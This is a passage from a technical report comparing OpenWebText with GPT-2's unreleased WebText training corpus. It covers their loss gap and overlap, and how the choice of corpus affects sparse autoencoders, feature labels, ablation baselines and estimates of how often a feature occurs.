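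Datasets with the same average document length can still differ in how widely their lengths vary. The median OpenWebText document has 3,185 characters, well below the average, because a minority of very long pages pulls the average up. OpenAI has not published a median for WebText to compare. According to Elazar and colleagues, OpenWebText's files have a ceiling of 100,000 characters because its builders split longer pages into pieces of that length instead of truncating them, so a few of its "documents" are fragments of one page. The shortest document has exactly 128 tokens when punctuation marks count as tokens, which suggests that Gokaslan and Cohen counted tokens in a similar way when they applied their minimum of 128.

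The sources of the two datasets can be compared less precisely. The New York Times ranks fifth in OpenAI's list of WebText's most frequent domains, and Gehman and colleagues note that nearly all of the most common domains in OpenWebText are news sites. News is evidently important in both, but this doesn't establish that any one newspaper has a similar share of each. Sharoff found far more news and political argument in jcpeterson's replica than in Wikipedia or a general crawl of British websites, so the emphasis on news probably reflects what Reddit's users tend to link to.

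OpenWebText's web addresses would allow a fuller comparison, because someone could use them to count its documents from each of the 1,000 domains on OpenAI's list. The results might also settle whether the list counts documents or links. A close replica should have about 330,000 Times documents if the list counts documents, and about 59,000 if it counts links. These figures are so far apart that even a mediocre replica could help to decide between them.

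### GPT-2's loss on the two corpora

A language model usually predicts text better when that text resembles its training data. The extra loss on text from a different distribution is called the domain gap. Andrej Karpathy measured the loss of all four GPT-2 models on OpenWebText for *nanoGPT*, a short open-source program for training such models. The perplexities in the table are calculated from his losses.

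| Model | Weights | Loss on OpenWebText (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 3.12 | 22.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 350 million | 2.84 | 17.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 2.67 | 14.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 2.54 | 12.7 |
| GPT-2 small after further training on OpenWebText | 124 million | about 2.85 | about 17.3 |

The losses for the four original models come from a small set of documents that nanoGPT reserves for validation. Karpathy also measured their losses on the rest of OpenWebText, and the results differ by at most 0.02 nats. OpenAI's models had no special exposure to either part, so this difference roughly indicates the noise in the measurements.

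For WebText itself, Gehman and colleagues report that GPT-2 small had a perplexity of 18.04 on an unreleased test set, which is a loss of ln 18.04, or 2.89 nats. The gap between the two corpora is therefore

3.12 − 2.89 = 0.23 nats per token

GPT-2 small's geometric mean probability for the correct next token was about 26 percent higher on WebText than on OpenWebText (e^0.23 ≈ 1.26).

The gap could mean that OpenWebText differs from GPT-2's training data, or just that its text is harder to predict. Karpathy's other results favour the first explanation. When he trained GPT-2 small further on OpenWebText, its loss on that dataset fell to about 2.85 nats, and a new model of the same size, trained only on OpenWebText, reached about the same loss. GPT-2 small has a similar loss on WebText, 2.89 nats. If OpenWebText were much harder to predict, the model trained only on it should have a noticeably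 higher loss.

Further training lowered the small model's loss by 0.27 nats on the same text, so the text's difficulty can't explain the improvement. The improvement is substantial, since GPT-2 medium, with almost three times as many weights, does only about as well on OpenWebText as the small model does after the extra training.

However, some of the 0.27 nats may come from additional training rather than from adapting to OpenWebText. Radford and colleagues reported that their models still underfit WebText, so more training on WebText would have helped too. The ideal check would be to train GPT-2 small further on OpenWebText and measure its loss on WebText. If OpenWebText is effectively more of the same text, the loss should fall on both datasets.

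While trying to make GPT-2 less toxic, Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 small further on OpenWebText, making three passes over about 150,000 documents, and then tested it on WebText. With randomly selected documents, each labelled as toxic or non-toxic, perplexity on WebText rose from 18.04 to 18.91, an increase of 0.05 nats in loss. It rose to 18.57 with only the least toxic documents and to 18.53 with only the most toxic. More training on OpenWebText thus made the model slightly worse at predicting WebText, as one would expect if the corpora really differ. The labels and the selection by toxicity complicate this interpretation, and restarting training can itself make a model temporarily worse. The experiment therefore supports a real difference between the corpora but doesn't establish its size.

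### What the 0.23 nats may include

The figure combines measurements by two groups who may have prepared their text differently. *nanoGPT* joins all the documents into one long sequence and tests the model on random stretches of 1,024 tokens. OpenWebText's documents average about 1,130 tokens, so a typical stretch starts in the middle of one document and often runs into another. At the start, the model has no earlier text to predict from, and after a boundary the earlier text is about something else. Gehman and colleagues don't describe how they divided WebText. If they ran short documents one at a time, GPT-2 had less context for each prediction, which would have raised its loss on WebText and made the gap look too small. If their documents mostly filled the window, GPT-2 had more relevant context than in the *nanoGPT* test, and the gap would look too large.

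The overlap between the corpora also makes the gap look smaller than it is, because GPT-2 trained on most of the 2.3 million shared documents. It probably predicts those slightly better than similar pages it never saw, which lowers its average loss on OpenWebText. Its loss on the WebText test set is not lowered in this way, provided that OpenAI kept that set separate from the training data.

Formatting differences could account for some of the gap even if the two datasets covered the same subjects. Suppose, for illustration, that the punctuation or spacing in an average OpenWebText document departs from WebText's usual style in 25 places, and that each departure adds 3 nats to GPT-2's total loss on the document. That adds 75 nats over 1,130 tokens, or 0.07 nats per token, which is more than a quarter of the gap. A model adapting to OpenWebText could quickly eliminate this kind of loss, since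 it would need to learn only a few conventions.

Loss can also vary substantially within WebText. GPT-2 small had a perplexity of 20.25, or a loss of 3.01 nats, on a "non-toxic subset" of the same test set. That is 0.12 nats higher than on the full set, about half the supposed gap between WebText and OpenWebText. It is unclear how Gehman and colleagues chose this subset, since elsewhere they use "non-toxic" both for all documents with toxicity scores below 0.5 and for the least toxic 2 percent.

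If they removed only the 4.3 percent of documents that scored as toxic, and those were of average length, the removed documents must have had a loss of only about 0.3 nats per token. GPT-2 small's loss on ordinary prose is much higher, but it could be that low on a page that repeats the same line many times. A block of repetitive pages might also explain why WebText's toxicity rates are so uniform. This is a guess, because a much narrower subset would explain the rise in perplexity just as well.

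Gehman and colleagues give no WebText loss for the three larger models, so the table can't show whether those models' domain gaps are larger or smaller. Larger models usually predict any English text better, so these models' lower losses on OpenWebText are not evidence that it resembles WebText.

### Similar text, different documents

The loss figures and the overlap measure different things. If someone split WebText at random into two halves, GPT-2 would have nearly the same loss on new text similar to either half, yet the halves would share no documents. A small domain gap is therefore compatible with any amount of overlap. Two corpora could also contain the same pages and still show a gap if only one had kept all the menus and comments.

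On the evidence so far, OpenWebText is a reasonable source of text like GPT-2's training data. It comes from the same website, has the same overall size and language, and is about equally hard to predict for a model trained on it. The domain gap is moderate. The match is less dependable for narrower properties, since the rates of several kinds of content differ by up to a factor of three in the Perspective scores. These differences matter for feature counts as well as for toxicity.

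Claims about particular documents have much weaker support. At least 29 percent of the documents match, but for most OpenWebText pages, researchers have no direct evidence that the page was in WebText. Elazar and colleagues likewise describe the similarity of the two corpora as unclear.

### A test with public data

None of the studies above directly compares OpenWebText with the held-out WebText sample. *SOL* used both, but for experiments on different models. A direct comparison would need no help from OpenAI and could remove several uncertainties in the existing figures.

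The sample's main file has 250,000 documents. A researcher could draw the same number from OpenWebText, cut them at 1,024 tokens, and match the two sets by length. GPT-2 small could process each document in both sets separately, starting from its first token. The difference in loss would then not depend on packing or context. Repeating the comparison between two random halves of the WebText sample would show how large a difference arises by chance.

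A second model could then predict which corpus each document came from. With equal numbers of documents from each corpus, chance accuracy is 50 percent. If the model's accuracy on new documents is a, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 2a − 1. This distance is the largest difference in the share of documents with any one property. An accuracy of 60 percent would mean that some property is at least 20 percentage points more common in one corpus, and the documents that the model classifies most confidently would help identify it. If standardising the punctuation and spacing sharply reduced accuracy, much of the difference would be in formatting.

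The same sample could improve on the 29 percent. For this purpose it doesn't matter that GPT-2 never trained on these documents, because they passed through WebText's pipeline like the rest. A researcher could search all of OpenWebText for each one and measure containment, the share of the WebText document's shingles that also appear in the other document:

C = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Here A is the WebText document and B is the OpenWebText one. Neither an extra footer in B nor an ending that OpenAI cut from A affects this measure. With 250,000 documents, the random error in an overlap near 29 percent would be about 0.2 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether OpenAI chose the sample at random, and in particular whether it shortened long documents or left them out.

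## What changes when interpretability tools are run on OpenWebText?

Some experiments on GPT-2 don't need a corpus. For example, a researcher can run the model on two chosen sentences, copy an activation from one run into the other, and record how the probabilities of the next word change. The result depends only on the weights and the two sentences, so it would be the same if OpenAI had published WebText.

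Other common tools need a lot of text, which for GPT-2 is usually OpenWebText. Researchers use it to train sparse autoencoders, to find the passages that most activate a neuron or feature, to compute average activations for ablation experiments, and to measure how much replacing the activations with an imperfect copy worsens the model's predictions.

### The text behind GPT-2's sparse autoencoders

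For a list of activations x, a basic SAE computes

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Vf + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list f records how strongly each feature is active, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

over the activations that GPT-2 produces on a corpus. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the SAE for using many features at once, and λ sets the balance. GPT-2's own weights stay fixed, so the corpus can't change how the model processes a given passage. It can change which features reduce the average most, and the dictionary has room for only a fixed number.

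In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) released 12 sparse autoencoders (SAEs), one for the activations entering each layer. Each learned about 25,000 features from 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, roughly 3 percent of the corpus, in sequences of 128 tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) trained eight SAEs of different sizes on the same amount of OpenWebText. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) and the Hugging Face release *gpt2 small sparse autoencoders* each used a billion tokens of OpenWebText.

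*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* trained its SAEs on only the first 256 tokens of each OpenWebText document and skipped shorter documents. The SAEs' dictionaries therefore reflect the openings of pages more than the endings, where footers and reader comments tend to be. After training, the paper also removed features that were active on fewer than one token in a million, so the corpus also affected which features were kept.

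Only OpenAI could have trained its SAEs for GPT-2 small on WebText itself. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes training them on layer 8 with contexts of 64 tokens. Neuronpedia lists OpenWebText as the training dataset of one of these SAEs, but this is Neuronpedia's label for a re-uploaded copy, not a statement by OpenAI. OpenAI's feature viewer shows activations on the Pile "instead of our internal training dataset", according to a note in the viewer quoted by Willison (2024). The note appears to be about the much larger SAE that OpenAI trained on GPT-4, so it doesn't establish which dataset OpenAI used for the GPT-2 SAEs.

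Outsiders could test whether OpenAI trained its SAE on WebText by comparing it with an SAE known to have been trained on OpenWebText. They would measure each SAE's reconstruction error on the held-out WebText sample and on OpenWebText. If OpenAI used WebText, its SAE should have a relative advantage on the WebText sample. The second SAE is needed because one corpus may be easier to reconstruct regardless of the training data. The advantage might be too small to detect.

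### Labels from top examples

A person or another language model labels a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. These passages can come from a different corpus than the training text, as in OpenAI's viewer.

Bloom's examples come from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. Neuronpedia's page on OpenAI's SAE uses the same number of OpenWebText prompts, of the same length. This sample size is enough for common features, but a feature active on one token in a million will have about three examples, and one active on one token in ten million has a 73 percent chance of having none. For rare features, sample size may matter more than whether the text came from WebText or OpenWebText.

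Individual neurons get labels in the same way. Neuronpedia added GPT-2 small's neurons in November 2026. Anyone comparing Neuronpedia's pages with those on Neuroscope, an older website that shows top examples for each neuron, should first check that both used the same text.

OpenAI ran the largest labelling project for GPT-2. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2. According to OpenAI's announcement, over 1,000 of the labels, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. The examples came from 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each. If OpenAI took these from WebText, the labels would be a rare case of public interpretability data based on GPT-2's own training distribution.

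Even so, the labels might not be accurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether neurons were active on all text that matched their labels and on no other text, and whether changing a neuron affected how the model handled the concept in its label. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no such effect. Gao and colleagues describe one way an inaccurate label can get a high score. A unit was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label covering every use of "stop" scored highly because the scoring method gave too much weight to covering the true cases and too little to excluding the others.

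A label can also be right for one corpus and wrong for another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran BERT, a Google language model, on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They recorded the final layer's summary of each sentence. They then picked neurons at random and read the ten sentences from one source that activated each neuron most.

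On Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. A researcher who had used only one of these sources would have had a clear explanation of the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

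Two annotators checked each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of top examples for neurons and in 4 of the 29 sets of randomly selected sentences. The average neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. Random directions in BERT's activation space, which aren't expected to mean anything, produced patterns about as often as neurons did, in 27 of 33 sets.

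Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT groups similar sentences. The sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same cluster, so they share a topic even if the direction doesn't represent it. Another corpus has different clusters, so its top sentences share a different topic. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there. But some directions did have a stable meaning. In 1.9 percent of the neuron-word pairs tested, far more than expected by chance, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four sources.

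This experiment shows that the illusion can occur, but it doesn't measure how large the illusion is for GPT-2 on OpenWebText. The four sources differed enough that a simple classifier could easily tell most of them apart using BERT's activations, whereas OpenWebText and WebText are both mostly English pages that Reddit users linked to. SAE features are also supposed to be more specific than neurons or random directions. A label based on OpenWebText examples is therefore likely to describe WebText better than a label based on Quora text describes a novel.

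OpenWebText and WebText also leave out some of the same text, including Wikipedia. A label that is wrong on Wikipedia text could look equally convincing on either dataset, so access to WebText would not reveal the mistake. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing explanations on several datasets, which researchers can already do with GPT-2.

### When the training corpus changes the features

A dictionary that lacks a feature is harder to fix than labels based on the wrong corpus, which can be corrected by running the same SAE on more text. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot model. They trained one SAE on the Pile and another on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both SAEs used the same settings, with 32,768 features and 400 million training tokens each.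 The table shows how much the model's loss rose, in nats per token, when each SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations.

| SAE's training text | Added loss on chats | Added loss on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 0.390 | 0.616 |
| The Pile | 0.502 | 0.280 |

Each SAE did better on the kind of text it was trained on. Using an SAE trained on a different kind added about 0.11 nats on chats and 0.34 on the Pile. These averages came from only 20 long examples and one SAE per dataset, so the exact figures are uncertain.

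The effect on a specific concept was larger. Earlier research had found a direction in the activations of chatbots that distinguishes harmful requests, which the model tends to refuse, from harmless ones. Kissane and colleagues tried to rebuild this direction from a few features of each SAE. A single feature from the chat SAE came closer than 32 features from the Pile SAE. They also trained SAEs on the base model, the version from before it became a chatbot. An SAE trained on the base model with chat data rebuilt the direction better than one trained on the chatbot with the Pile, so for this task the text mattered more than the version of the model.

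The likely reason is that some subjects are more common in one corpus than in the other. If a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, and including it lowers the training loss by g on each of them, it lowers the average loss by pg. Training tends to fill the dictionary with features for which pg is large, though features also interact. If a subject is half as common in OpenWebText as in WebText, p is halved for its features, and one that would only just have been included could be left out. Severe toxicity, as measured by Perspective, is more common in WebText, so an SAE trained on WebText might have more detailed features for abusive text.

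The most direct evidence on GPT-2 is a 2025 forum post, *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, which compared SAEs with 12,288 features trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. A feature counted as matched if the other SAE had one pointing in nearly the same direction. Two SAEs trained on OpenWebText from different random starting points matched on 54.85 percent of features. An SAE trained on OpenWebText matched one trained on RedPajama, a broader dataset, on 23.56 percent of features, and one trained on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, on 15.45 percent.

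The author didn't compare OpenWebText with the Pile, on the grounds that OpenWebText is a subset of it. That reason is wrong, since the Pile's replica of WebText is OpenWebText2. Even if OpenWebText were a subset, the comparison would have been useful, because the rest of the Pile is very different.

### Training on GPT-2's own text

Researchers can also avoid replicas altogether. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, trained SAEs on text that models generated freely when given only the marker that starts a text. GPT-2 small produced about 111 million tokens. The method is appealing for GPT-2 because the model learned to imitate WebText and can generate unlimited text like it. However, this text also contains GPT-2's mistakes and underrepresents whatever GPT-2 rarely writes.

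Cho and colleagues compared SAEs for GPT-2 small trained on text the model had generated, on the Pile and on FineWeb, a filtered crawl of the web. For each corpus, they trained two SAEs from different random starts and measured the share of features that matched one to one. The share was 54.1 percent for the Pile, 52.6 percent for GPT-2's own text and 52.1 percent for FineWeb. They write that self-generated data gave the lowest share for every model, but in their GPT-2 figures FineWeb's share is the lowest. With one pair of SAEs per corpus, differences this small mean little.

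Less suitable text did lower the matching share. For Pythia 2.8B, which was trained on the Pile, the share was 29 percent with self-generated text and between 13 and 22 percent with three datasets of instructions and answers. These results suggest that ordinary web text is a reasonable choice for a model trained on the web. But they measure how well two SAEs trained on the same corpus match, and two SAEs could match while both lacked the same features.

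Another result gives some support to using the real training data. Cho and colleagues call a feature "fake" if it is active on more than a tenth of the tokens in random, meaningless sequences. In five of seven models, SAEs trained on the model's own generated text had fewer fake features than SAEs trained on web text. The exceptions were the two Pythia models, possibly because the web datasets in the comparison overlap closely with Pythia's training data, as the researchers suggest. If so, training GPT-2's SAEs on WebText might also reduce fake features, though two exceptions are weak evidence for this.

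### Ablation averages and added loss

In an ablation experiment, a researcher removes one part's contribution to the model and sees what gets worse. Zero ablation replaces the part's output with zeros and needs no corpus. However, zeros may be nothing like what the rest of the model normally receives, so many researchers use mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over some text. The result then depends on a corpus even when the test prompts are fixed.

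Suppose a component's output along some direction is 2 on news and 0 on everything else. Its average is 1.0 over a corpus where half the tokens are news, and 1.2 over a corpus where 60 percent are. On a news prompt, mean ablation lowers the output by 1.0 with the first corpus and by 0.8 with the second, so the component could look a fifth less important with the second. On any other prompt, ablation raises the output from 0 to 1.0 with the first corpus and to 1.2 with the second.

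The difference between OpenWebText and WebText is probably smaller than this for most components, but it could be larger for a component that handles a subject the two datasets cover unequally. Researchers can check a result by repeating the experiment with averages from the held-out WebText sample. They can also avoid web corpora altogether by averaging over prompts written for the task or by swapping activations between two specific prompts.

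Ablation also serves as the baseline for judging SAEs. A common score is the share of loss recovered:

R = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_clean)

L_clean is the model's normal loss, and L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. The smallest dictionary in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* scores 0.915 with one baseline and 0.876 with the other. The higher score is presumably for zero ablation. If so, zero ablation adds nearly 1.5 times as much loss as mean ablation.

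Gao and colleagues warn that zero ablation does so much damage that even a poor SAE scores well against it. Their largest SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2 percent of the loss against that baseline, but with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

The added loss, L_SAE − L_clean, is simpler to report. Bloom gives GPT-2 small's normal loss as about 3.3 nats and its loss with a single SAE as 3.32 to 3.57, depending on the layer. The worst SAEs therefore add about as much loss as moving from WebText to OpenWebText does. The domain gap mostly cancels out when both losses are measured on the same text, but it would invalidate a comparison between a normal loss on WebText and an SAE's loss on OpenWebText.

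The added loss can still depend on the corpus, as it did in Kissane and colleagues' table. Bloom trained and tested the SAEs on OpenWebText, which probably makes them look slightly better than they would on WebText and considerably better than they would on code or chats.

An effect of sequence length can be mistaken for an effect of the corpus, as one attempt to replicate Bloom's results shows. In the comments under the post, another researcher reported much higher losses with the same SAEs. Bloom suggested a different dataset as one possible cause, but the problem remained on OpenWebText. The losses were higher because the researcher had tested the SAEs on sequences longer than the 128 tokens used in training. With 128-token sequences, the results matched Bloom's.

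GPT-2 adds a separate learned signal for each position in the text, and SAEs trained on short sequences are never trained on the later positions. *understanding positional features in layer 0 saes* found that past the training length, features for particular words become noisy and some features activate on unrelated words. Anyone testing an SAE on the held-out WebText sample should first cut the documents to the SAE's training length, or they could mistake this effect for a difference between the corpora.

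### Is OpenWebText close enough?

The best argument for using OpenWebText is that SAEs vary a lot even when trained on the same corpus. Two OpenWebText SAEs that differ only in their random starting points don't match on about 45 percent of their features. Two SAEs trained on WebText would presumably differ to a similar extent, so there is no single set of WebText features that researchers are missing. A claim that depends on one feature from one SAE is fragile whichever corpus was used. Smaller SAEs are more consistent, and two OpenWebText SAEs with 3,072 features each matched on 83 percent of them.

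The experiments that found large corpus effects compared texts that differ much more than WebText and OpenWebText do, such as chats with the Pile, or children's stories with web pages. For a typical feature of GPT-2, replacing WebText with OpenWebText probably matters less than the SAE's random initialization or dictionary size. This is less certain for rare features and for subjects that the two corpora cover unequally, and even less certain for claims that a feature is absent. If an SAE trained on OpenWebText has no feature for something, GPT-2 may still represent it.

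Researchers could test the assumption directly by training an SAE on the held-out WebText sample. At an average of 500 tokens per document, the sample would contain about 130 million tokens, compared with the 300 million or more used in typical training runs. That may still be enough, because Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, found that SAEs can train on the same activations many times with little loss of quality. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, reconstruction stopped improving noticeably at 20 to 40 million distinct activations for a dictionary of about 16,000 features, and at 40 to 80 million for one of about 32,000.

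GPT-2 may need a different amount of text. Koriagin and colleagues also point out that repetition can't add a feature that never occurs in the text. If occurrences were independent, a feature active on a fraction p of tokens would be absent from U tokens with probability (1 − p)ᵁ. For a feature active on one token in 100 million, that probability is about 27 percent with the WebText sample and 5 percent with Bloom's 300 million tokens. The sample would be adequate for all but the rarest features.

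The experiment would need at least two SAEs trained on the WebText sample and two on an equal amount of OpenWebText, with documents cut to the same lengths. If features matched about as often between SAEs from different corpora as between SAEs from the same corpus, the choice of corpus would make little difference to the dictionary. If they matched less often, it would be worth examining the features found repeatedly with WebText but never with OpenWebText.

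## Can we know how often a feature occurred in GPT-2's training data?

A researcher with a trained SAE can run it on any text and count how often each feature is active. A feature's activation frequency on a corpus is

p = (tokens on which the feature is active) / (all tokens in the corpus)

Every feature has a frequency in WebText, but only OpenAI could count it directly. This frequency is how often the feature would occur if someone ran the finished GPT-2 over WebText, not how often it occurred during training, when the weights were still changing and the feature had yet to form.

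The answer also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, but it also activates more weakly on similar bridges and other monuments. Counting every activation above zero would overstate how often the text mentions the bridge.

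A feature's frequency also depends on the SAE. In the smallest of the three dictionaries, a single feature covers San Francisco, while the largest has eleven narrower ones, each presumably rarer. SAEs trained from different random starting points can also learn different features, both in GPT-2 and in other models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that such SAEs for one part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their features. A report of a feature's frequency therefore needs to include the SAE and the threshold as well as the corpus.

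### Why a feature's rarity matters

GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions to represent many thousands of features. According to the theory of superposition, networks manage this by giving features directions that are not quite perpendicular. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like a slight activation of others. Rare features are seldom active together, so they can share space with little interference.

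Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with small networks that compress a list of artificial features x into fewer numbers and then try to recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature is zero most of the time, and its column in W shows how the network stores it. A network may leave a feature out, store it in dimensions it shares with other features, or give it a dimension of its own. Which of these happens depends on how often the feature is active and how heavily the loss weights errors in it.

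In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues had a small network represent five features in two dimensions, with each feature active 5 percent of the time. The network arranged them as a regular pentagon. When the researchers made one feature more common, the others moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, and below a certain frequency the network abruptly dropped it and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs. Near that threshold, a modest error in estimating a feature's frequency could lead a researcher to predict the wrong outcome. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

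In later toy models, the importance of feature frequency depends on the degree of superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used 1,000 features whose frequencies were proportional to 1/i, where i is a feature's frequency rank. With no superposition, a network with m dimensions ideally represents the m most frequent features and loses the rest, so the way loss falls with size depends on how the frequencies are distributed. With strong superposition, loss followed a power law under several frequency distributions, so the exact frequencies mattered less.

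Which features occur together also matters. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Some networks stored "December" close to "Christmas", and the interference between them was useful because the presence of one word helped to recover the other. Prieto and colleagues repeated their main results on OpenWebText, so this general theory doesn't depend on having any particular corpus, but testing how GPT-2 itself stores its features does require WebText's frequencies.

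*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measured, for each of 25 kinds of fact, how well a single linear map could turn a model's representation of a subject, such as France, into its answer, such as Paris. The map's quality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often, on average, the subjects and answers appeared together in training. Good maps consistently formed above about 1,000 joint appearances in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. All three models have public training data.

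Nobody knows the equivalent threshold for GPT-2 small, which is much smaller than any of these models. The thresholds are also counts over all of training, so to apply them to GPT-2 we would need to know how many passes OpenAI made over WebText.

### Which concepts get a feature

Templeton and colleagues also tested whether a concept's frequency predicts that an SAE will have a feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but their largest SAE had features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. They took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often the text mentioned each one. Elements mentioned often almost always had a feature, while those mentioned rarely did not.

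The frequency above which a dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept was similar across the categories. It was slightly below 1 divided by the dictionary's number of live features (those that were active at least once in a test sample). A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with around a billion live features. If the same rule held for GPT-2 small, a dictionary of 25,000 live features would tend to include concepts mentioned more than about once in 25,000 tokens.

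This result doesn't show whether the model's training text or the SAE's matters more. Anthropic used a very similar mixture for both, so Templeton and colleagues say they could not separate the two. Some evidence suggests that the SAE's text matters independently. According to *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), SAEs organise around the most common short sequences of tokens in their input. The most common tokens each get their own feature, while less common ones share features.

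GPT-2 could help separate the two explanations because its public SAEs were trained on a different corpus than the model was. A researcher could compare the held-out WebText sample with OpenWebText and look for concepts that are several times more common in one than in the other. If the OpenWebText counts were better than the WebText counts at predicting which concepts have features, that would suggest that the SAE's own training text was responsible. For questions about the SAE's dictionary alone, OpenWebText may even be the right corpus to count.

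### How wrong could an OpenWebText count be?

Suppose that a feature is active on 0.5 percent of tokens in toxic documents and 0.01 percent of tokens elsewhere, in both corpora. If s is the share of toxic documents, and toxic and other documents have the same average length, the feature's overall frequency is

p = s × 0.5% + (1 − s) × 0.01%

*RealToxicityPrompts* gives toxic shares of 2.1 percent for OpenWebText and 4.3 percent for WebText. The frequencies are then:

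- OpenWebText: 0.021 × 0.5% + 0.979 × 0.01% = 0.020%
- WebText: 0.043 × 0.5% + 0.957 × 0.01% = 0.031%

The feature would be about 1.5 times as common in WebText as in OpenWebText. Counting it on all 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText would give 0.020 percent with almost no random error, but that would still be a third below its frequency in WebText.

The bias depends on how concentrated the feature is. A feature active only in toxic documents would be twice as common in WebText as in OpenWebText, but there would be no bias if it were equally active in all documents. A feature found only in documents that Perspective labels as severely toxic would be 2.9 times as common in WebText, and one found only in flirtatious documents would be barely half as common. Since the WebText scores look suspiciously uniform, even the direction of these biases is uncertain.

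A researcher who trusts the figures for WebText's shares of toxic and other documents can partly correct for this by measuring a feature's frequency separately in each group of OpenWebText documents, then weighting the results by WebText's shares. This works only if the feature is equally frequent within each group in both corpora. It also requires knowing each group's share of WebText, and few such shares are known apart from those based on Perspective labels.

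### Why overall similarity doesn't settle it

It is tempting to argue that two corpora this similar must give similar frequencies. This is a reasonable argument for common features. If d is the total variation distance between the corpora, measured over tokens and the text before them, then

|p(WebText) − p(OpenWebText)| ≤ d

Even a small d, such as 1 percent, leaves a wide range for a rare feature. A feature active on 0.02 percent of OpenWebText's tokens could be active on anywhere from none to 1.02 percent of WebText's, and the upper end is 51 times its OpenWebText frequency. To guarantee that the two frequencies are within a factor of two, d would have to be at most half the OpenWebText frequency, which is 0.01 percent for this feature and 0.00005 percent for one active on one token in a million.

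No available test could establish that the corpora are this close. Training a classifier to tell them apart gives a lower limit on d, but this argument needs an upper limit. GPT-2's average loss doesn't help either, because a rare feature has too little effect on it. If a feature is active on one token in a million, and the loss on each of those tokens rises by 10 nats, the average loss rises by 0.00001 nats. But the losses on two parts of OpenWebText differ by up to 0.02 nats.

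### Counting on the held-out sample

The held-out sample avoids this problem because it comes from WebText itself. OpenAI doesn't give its number of tokens, but the lengths of the shortest and longest documents put the total between 10 million and 266 million. Running GPT-2's tokenizer on the files would give the exact figure. The calculations below use the earlier estimate of 130 million, which assumes an average of 500 tokens per document.

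If tokens were independent, the standard error of a frequency p measured on N tokens would be

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

The feature in the example above would be active on about 40,000 of the sample's tokens. The standard error of its estimated frequency would be 0.00015 percentage points, or 0.5 percent of the frequency, which is easily small enough to distinguish 0.031 percent from 0.020 percent.

Tokens in the same document are not independent, however. A page about football may activate a football feature a hundred times, and those hundred activations are much weaker evidence than one activation on each of a hundred pages. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

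D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of tokens per document and ρ is the correlation between two tokens of the same document in whether the feature is active. In the example, the difference between toxic and other documents makes ρ about 0.003. With 500 tokens per document, D is about 2.6, so the standard error is 1.6 times as large, or 0.8 percent of the frequency. Real features probably cluster more than this. A researcher can avoid estimating ρ by repeatedly drawing whole documents at random from the sample, with replacement, and seeing how much the frequency varies between draws.

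### When a feature never activates

If a feature never fires on N independent tokens, its frequency is below about 3/N, with 95 percent confidence. This is called the rule of three. It holds because a feature of frequency p has a (1 − p)ᴺ chance of never firing on N tokens, and that chance falls to about 5 percent when pN is 3.

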